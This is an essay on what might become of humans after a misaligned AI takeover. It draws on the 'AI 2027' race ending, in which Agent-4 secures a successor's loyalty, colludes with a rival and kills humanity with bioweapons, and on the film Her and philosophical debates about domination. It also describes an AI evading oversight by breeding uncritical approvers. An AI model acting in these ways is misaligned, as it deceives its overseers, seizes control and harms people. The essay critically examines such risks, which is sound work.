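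People who were spared might not have restful lives. Musk told Patel, half joking, that if the world is a simulation, whoever runs it will stop running it once it gets boring. People kept in a reserve because they are interesting really would face that risk, and interesting times are often bad ones. Historians have written far more about 1914, when the First World War began, than about 1913. On TheZvi, Mowshowitz doubted that people would have a good time if an AI made humanity as interesting to itself as possible. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, a list of possible futures from the physicist Max Tegmark, includes a "Zookeeper" AI whose humans feel like zoo animals and lament their fate.

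If the AI kept people only as digital records, they would not be alive unless it or someone else ran the records. Yudkowsky and Soares think this would most plausibly happen if aliens bought the records. They write on the If Anyone Builds It website that the digitised people in an alien zoo could then debate whether it was "technically true" that everyone had died.

For people whom an AI found useful, the closest comparison may be farm animals. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do* accepts the comparison but argues that the outcome needn't be catastrophic, since people "farmed" for the benefits they bring might flourish more than they have on their own. Farmers give their animals food, shelter and protection from wolves, but they also breed them for what they produce. Wild sheep shed their coats every year, while most farmed sheep keep growing wool and suffer if nobody shears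 them. An AI that decided which workers had children could likewise produce people who were very good at their jobs but couldn't live without the AI, and at the extreme it might want only their brains.

People spared because they were cheap to keep would probably have the most freedom in daily life, since an AI that had not yet used their land would have little interest in how they lived on it. It would also not care whether they could support themselves. Roughly half the world's people depend on food grown with synthetic fertiliser, which is made mostly from natural gas, so an AI that took over the gas fields and ports could starve billions without aiming to harm anyone.

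The survivors would live on whatever land the AI wanted least, and only until it wanted that land too. In the 1870s the Osage bought a reservation in the hills of what is now Oklahoma. One of their leaders argued that white settlers would leave them alone there because the land was too rocky to farm. Prospectors struck oil on it in 1897. In the 1920s, people after the oil money murdered about two dozen Osage, and perhaps many more.

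An AI that cared slightly about people could give them a small protected world. If it cared about each person, it might keep everyone, and it would have little reason to interfere with most of what they did. It would still have to stop them from building a rival AI, and it would eventually have to limit how many children they had, because continued population growth would exhaust any fixed supply of resources. If the population grew by 1 percent a year, a little faster than now, in about 1,200 years human bodies alone would use as much power as all the sunlight that reaches Earth.

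### How people die in AI 2027

A story can show what an author has to assume to reach a particular ending, though not what an AI would do. AI 2027 is a detailed scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published in 2025 with four co-authors, including Scott Alexander. It has two endings, and in the "slowdown" ending humans stay in control. In the "race" ending, which the group wrote first because it seemed the most plausible, a fictional company called OpenBrain keeps using a system called Agent-4 despite signs that it can't be trusted. Agent-4 designs its successor to be loyal to Agent-4. The successor makes a deal with its Chinese rival, and the two design Consensus-1, which serves both AIs and has no competitor.

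1. In 2028 people are useful. They pour into special economic zones, where an AI guides them through every detail of building factories, using phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year the zones are making a million robots a month.
2. In 2029 most people have no useful work. Some go through the motions of their old jobs, and others live on a luxurious basic income. There are cures for most diseases and no more poverty. Everyone knows that the AIs could overpower them, but trust grows with each week in which nothing happens.
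3. In early 2030 the robot economy has filled the zones and large parts of the ocean. For about three months Consensus-1 builds around people, covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels.
4. In mid-2030 it decides that people are too much in the way. It releases a dozen biological weapons, waits until they have silently infected almost everyone, and sets them off with a chemical spray. Drones kill the survivors. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies for future study or revival.

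All three common reasons for sparing people come up in this story, but none of them lasts. People's work protects them for a year or two, and then the spare room on Earth protects them for another three months. Brain scans are enough to satisfy whatever interest Consensus-1 takes in them. In 2029, their most comfortable year, they are safe mainly because Consensus-1 is cautious and wants to be surer of winning.

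By 2035 Consensus-1's robots are spreading through the solar system, and laboratories, data centres and particle colliders cover the Earth. Bioengineered creatures sit in something like offices all day, looking at readouts and excitedly approving of everything. They resemble people but are "to humans what corgis are to wolves". They exist because their approval satisfies some of Agent-4's drives.

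The scenario doesn't explain where these drives come from, but training could produce them. Suppose training rewards an AI for work that people approve of, and the AI comes to want approval. As long as only people can give approval, the AI will act just like one that wants to please people. Once it can design its own audience, it can get approval without pleasing people, by breeding creatures that approve more readily and don't ask for evidence that its work is safe.

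People liked some of what wolves could do, such as guarding, hunting and keeping company, and bred animals that did it better. There are now hundreds of millions of dogs and only a few hundred thousand wolves, and people once exterminated wolves across most of Western Europe. A corgi may well have a happier life than a wolf, but that didn't help the wolves. Similarly, an AI could highly value something very like people and still have no reason to spare the people who already exist.

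The ending of "AI 2027" assumes that Consensus-1 doesn't care enough about people to keep them alive. Greenblatt thinks an AI would probably have at least a small reason to do so. With such a reason, Consensus-1 might have stopped at the icecaps, or moved people into shelters before it took their land.

### How people live in *Her*

In Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), the AIs leave people behind. Theodore, a lonely man who writes other people's letters for a living, falls in love with Samantha, the AI operating system on his computer. He learns that she is talking to thousands of other people at the same time and is in love with hundreds of them. She and the other systems upgrade themselves until they can run without matter, then leave for a place Theodore wouldn't understand. Afterward, he writes to his ex-wife and goes up to the roof with a friend to watch the sun rise.

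Nobody dies, and people are as free as before. Spike Art Magazine's *Spike Jonze's New Film Her* suggests that the realistic question is why superintelligent minds would want anything to do with us. It adds that even the futurist Ray Kurzweil neglects the possibility that they might be less obsessed with us than we are with them.

An AI that loses interest in people can still harm them, as Consensus-1 shows. People survive in *Her* because the AIs need nothing on Earth, which Jonze arranges with a line or two about running without matter. Real computers need metal and electricity. If Samantha and the other AIs had needed them too, the nearest supplies would have been on Earth, where people live.

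The film also ends before anyone builds a replacement. The company that made Samantha still has its engineers and many heartbroken customers, so it could release a new version within months, and that one might not leave. The departing AIs could prevent this by leaving a guard behind. People would then be safe from the next AI, but something much more powerful than them would decide what they could build.

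### The pets of a kind owner

In Darrach's article, Minsky warned just before his remark about pets that once computers got control, people might never get it back. "We would survive at their sufferance," he said. Sparrow thinks this is the main problem with the future Minsky imagined, because people would not be free even if the superintelligence were kind. Most people who worry about superintelligence focus instead on how to make it kind.

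He takes his idea of freedom from the philosopher Philip Pettit. Pettit defines domination as one party's ability to interfere arbitrarily in some of another's choices, and it is a matter of degree. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the stronger party to take account of the weaker one's interests or opinions. The stronger party can therefore dominate the weaker one without ever interfering. In one of Pettit's examples, a rider lets a horse go wherever it likes, but the horse still isn't free because the rider can pick up the reins at any moment.

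Governments interfere with people all the time, but citizens can still be free if they can challenge their government's decisions and, as a last resort, overthrow it. Nobody could overthrow a superintelligence, so Sparrow thinks it would be people's master even if it asked them what they wanted and then did it, or was certain never to want to harm them. To leave them free, it would have to be unable to act against their interests, and he doubts that anyone could build a superintelligence like that.

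Pettit also has an "eyeball test", which people pass if they can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow expects people to fail it with a superintelligence. They would try to please it, as dogs and cats try to please their owners, and would find it hard to make plans while worrying about how it might respond. The prosperous public of 2029 in AI 2027 would also fail, because they all know what the AIs could do to them.

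In *Freedom, AI and God*, the philosopher Morgan Luck (2024) accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people, but disputes that this would have to be bad. Luck points out that Sparrow's argument works equally well against God, who could interfere in anyone's choices and whom nobody could overthrow or look in the eye as an equal. Anyone who would be glad if a perfectly good God existed must therefore think the argument is flawed.

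Luck argues that people should want only as much freedom as they can have while something wise and good is still able to stop them from doing terrible things. In one of his imaginary futures, humanity grows decadent and fearful and decides to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten its comforts. Humanity destroys or subjugates all other sentient life if its AI can't act against human wishes, but an AI that can do so stops the attack. Luck thinks the second outcome is clearly better, although the AI in it dominates people. He adds that parents dominate their children, and that taking this power away would do the children more harm than good.

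That defence requires an AI that interferes only for the right reasons, and Luck isn't particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would meet that condition. An AI that kept people to study them, to use their labour, or because it hadn't yet needed their land certainly wouldn't. Even an AI that cared slightly about people would give their wishes only a tiny weight against everything else it wanted. Luck's defence therefore hardly applies to most of the people in the table.

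A simpler reply is that a pet's life can be good. Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, said in 2015 that people would want to be the family pet, with someone taking care of them all the time. A person with good health, close friends and absorbing work may seldom think about who could take them away. Most people in history have lived under rulers they couldn't remove, and few would have preferred to die.

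This doesn't refute Sparrow, because he is comparing life as a pet with a world in which nobody builds a superintelligence, and he concludes that people should think again about building one. Luck illustrates the difference with a hijacked plane. You shouldn't board a flight if the best you can hope for is a hijacking that everyone survives, but surviving matters a great deal to a passenger who is already on board.

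### Alive, with almost nothing

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes human extinction from permanent disempowerment, in which people lose all meaningful influence and any way to regain it. Disempowerment can begin without a disaster. In *AI 2027*, it has happened by 2029, when nobody has died and share prices are at a record high.

In Redwood Research's notes, Greenblatt wrote that he thinks extinction is fairly unlikely even after a takeover, but that he still expects the future to be much less good. One reason is that people would lose control. People have outlasted terrible governments partly because rulers die, quarrel with their generals or lose wars. An AI wouldn't age, could keep copies of itself, and would have no rivals after a complete takeover. If it were wrong about how people should live, the mistake could last as long as the AI did, even if everyone could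 see it.

The other reason is the loss of resources. If an AI left people only Earth and the sunlight that reaches it, they would have about one part in 2 × 10^30 of the starlight in the galaxies that probes from Earth could reach (treating every star as equal to the Sun). If the AI gave people a billionth of all its resources, they would get about four galaxies' worth, or 125 stars for each person now alive. In both cases people would lose nearly all the resources they could have had, but in the second they would still be vastly richer than they are today.

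Earth alone could support 10^17 more lives, over 800,000 times as many as there have been so far, if it held eight billion people at a time, each living for 80 years, for the billion years or so before the Sun makes it too hot. Whether such a future counts as a disaster depends on whether one compares it with the past or with what people could have had. Someone who cares mainly about family and friends might not miss the other galaxies, and would have more reason to worry about the loss of control.

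Yudkowsky and Soares are impatient with people who take comfort in this kind of survival. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, they compare it to drinking poison because a brilliant doctor might find a cure that leaves you merely paralysed from the neck down.

Musk seems more willing to accept both losses. He told Patel in February 2026 that AI might exceed the sum of all human intelligence within five or six years, and that human intelligence would eventually be less than 1 percent of the total. He thought it would then be impossible for people to keep control of AI. He described himself as very pro-human and wanted to make sure people were at least "along for the ride". But he said that a future full of intelligence would be good, and that it would "ideally" include human intelligence.

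Mowshowitz credited Musk with admitting that people would lose control, but noted that Musk was planning to build a superintelligence anyway, and thought that in practice Musk was paving the way for a future without humans. Patel, who was more sympathetic, thought it very implausible that people would end up with 99 percent of the control, and suggested aiming for a civilisation in which many kinds of intelligence could get along. People might then have much more than a pet has, as long as they kept enough power that the other intelligences needed their agreement.

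Rob Bensinger, who works with Yudkowsky and Soares, rejected the idea that people's only chance was for an AI to decide they were worth bringing along. Nobody has built a superintelligence yet, and people can still call for an international ban on developing one.
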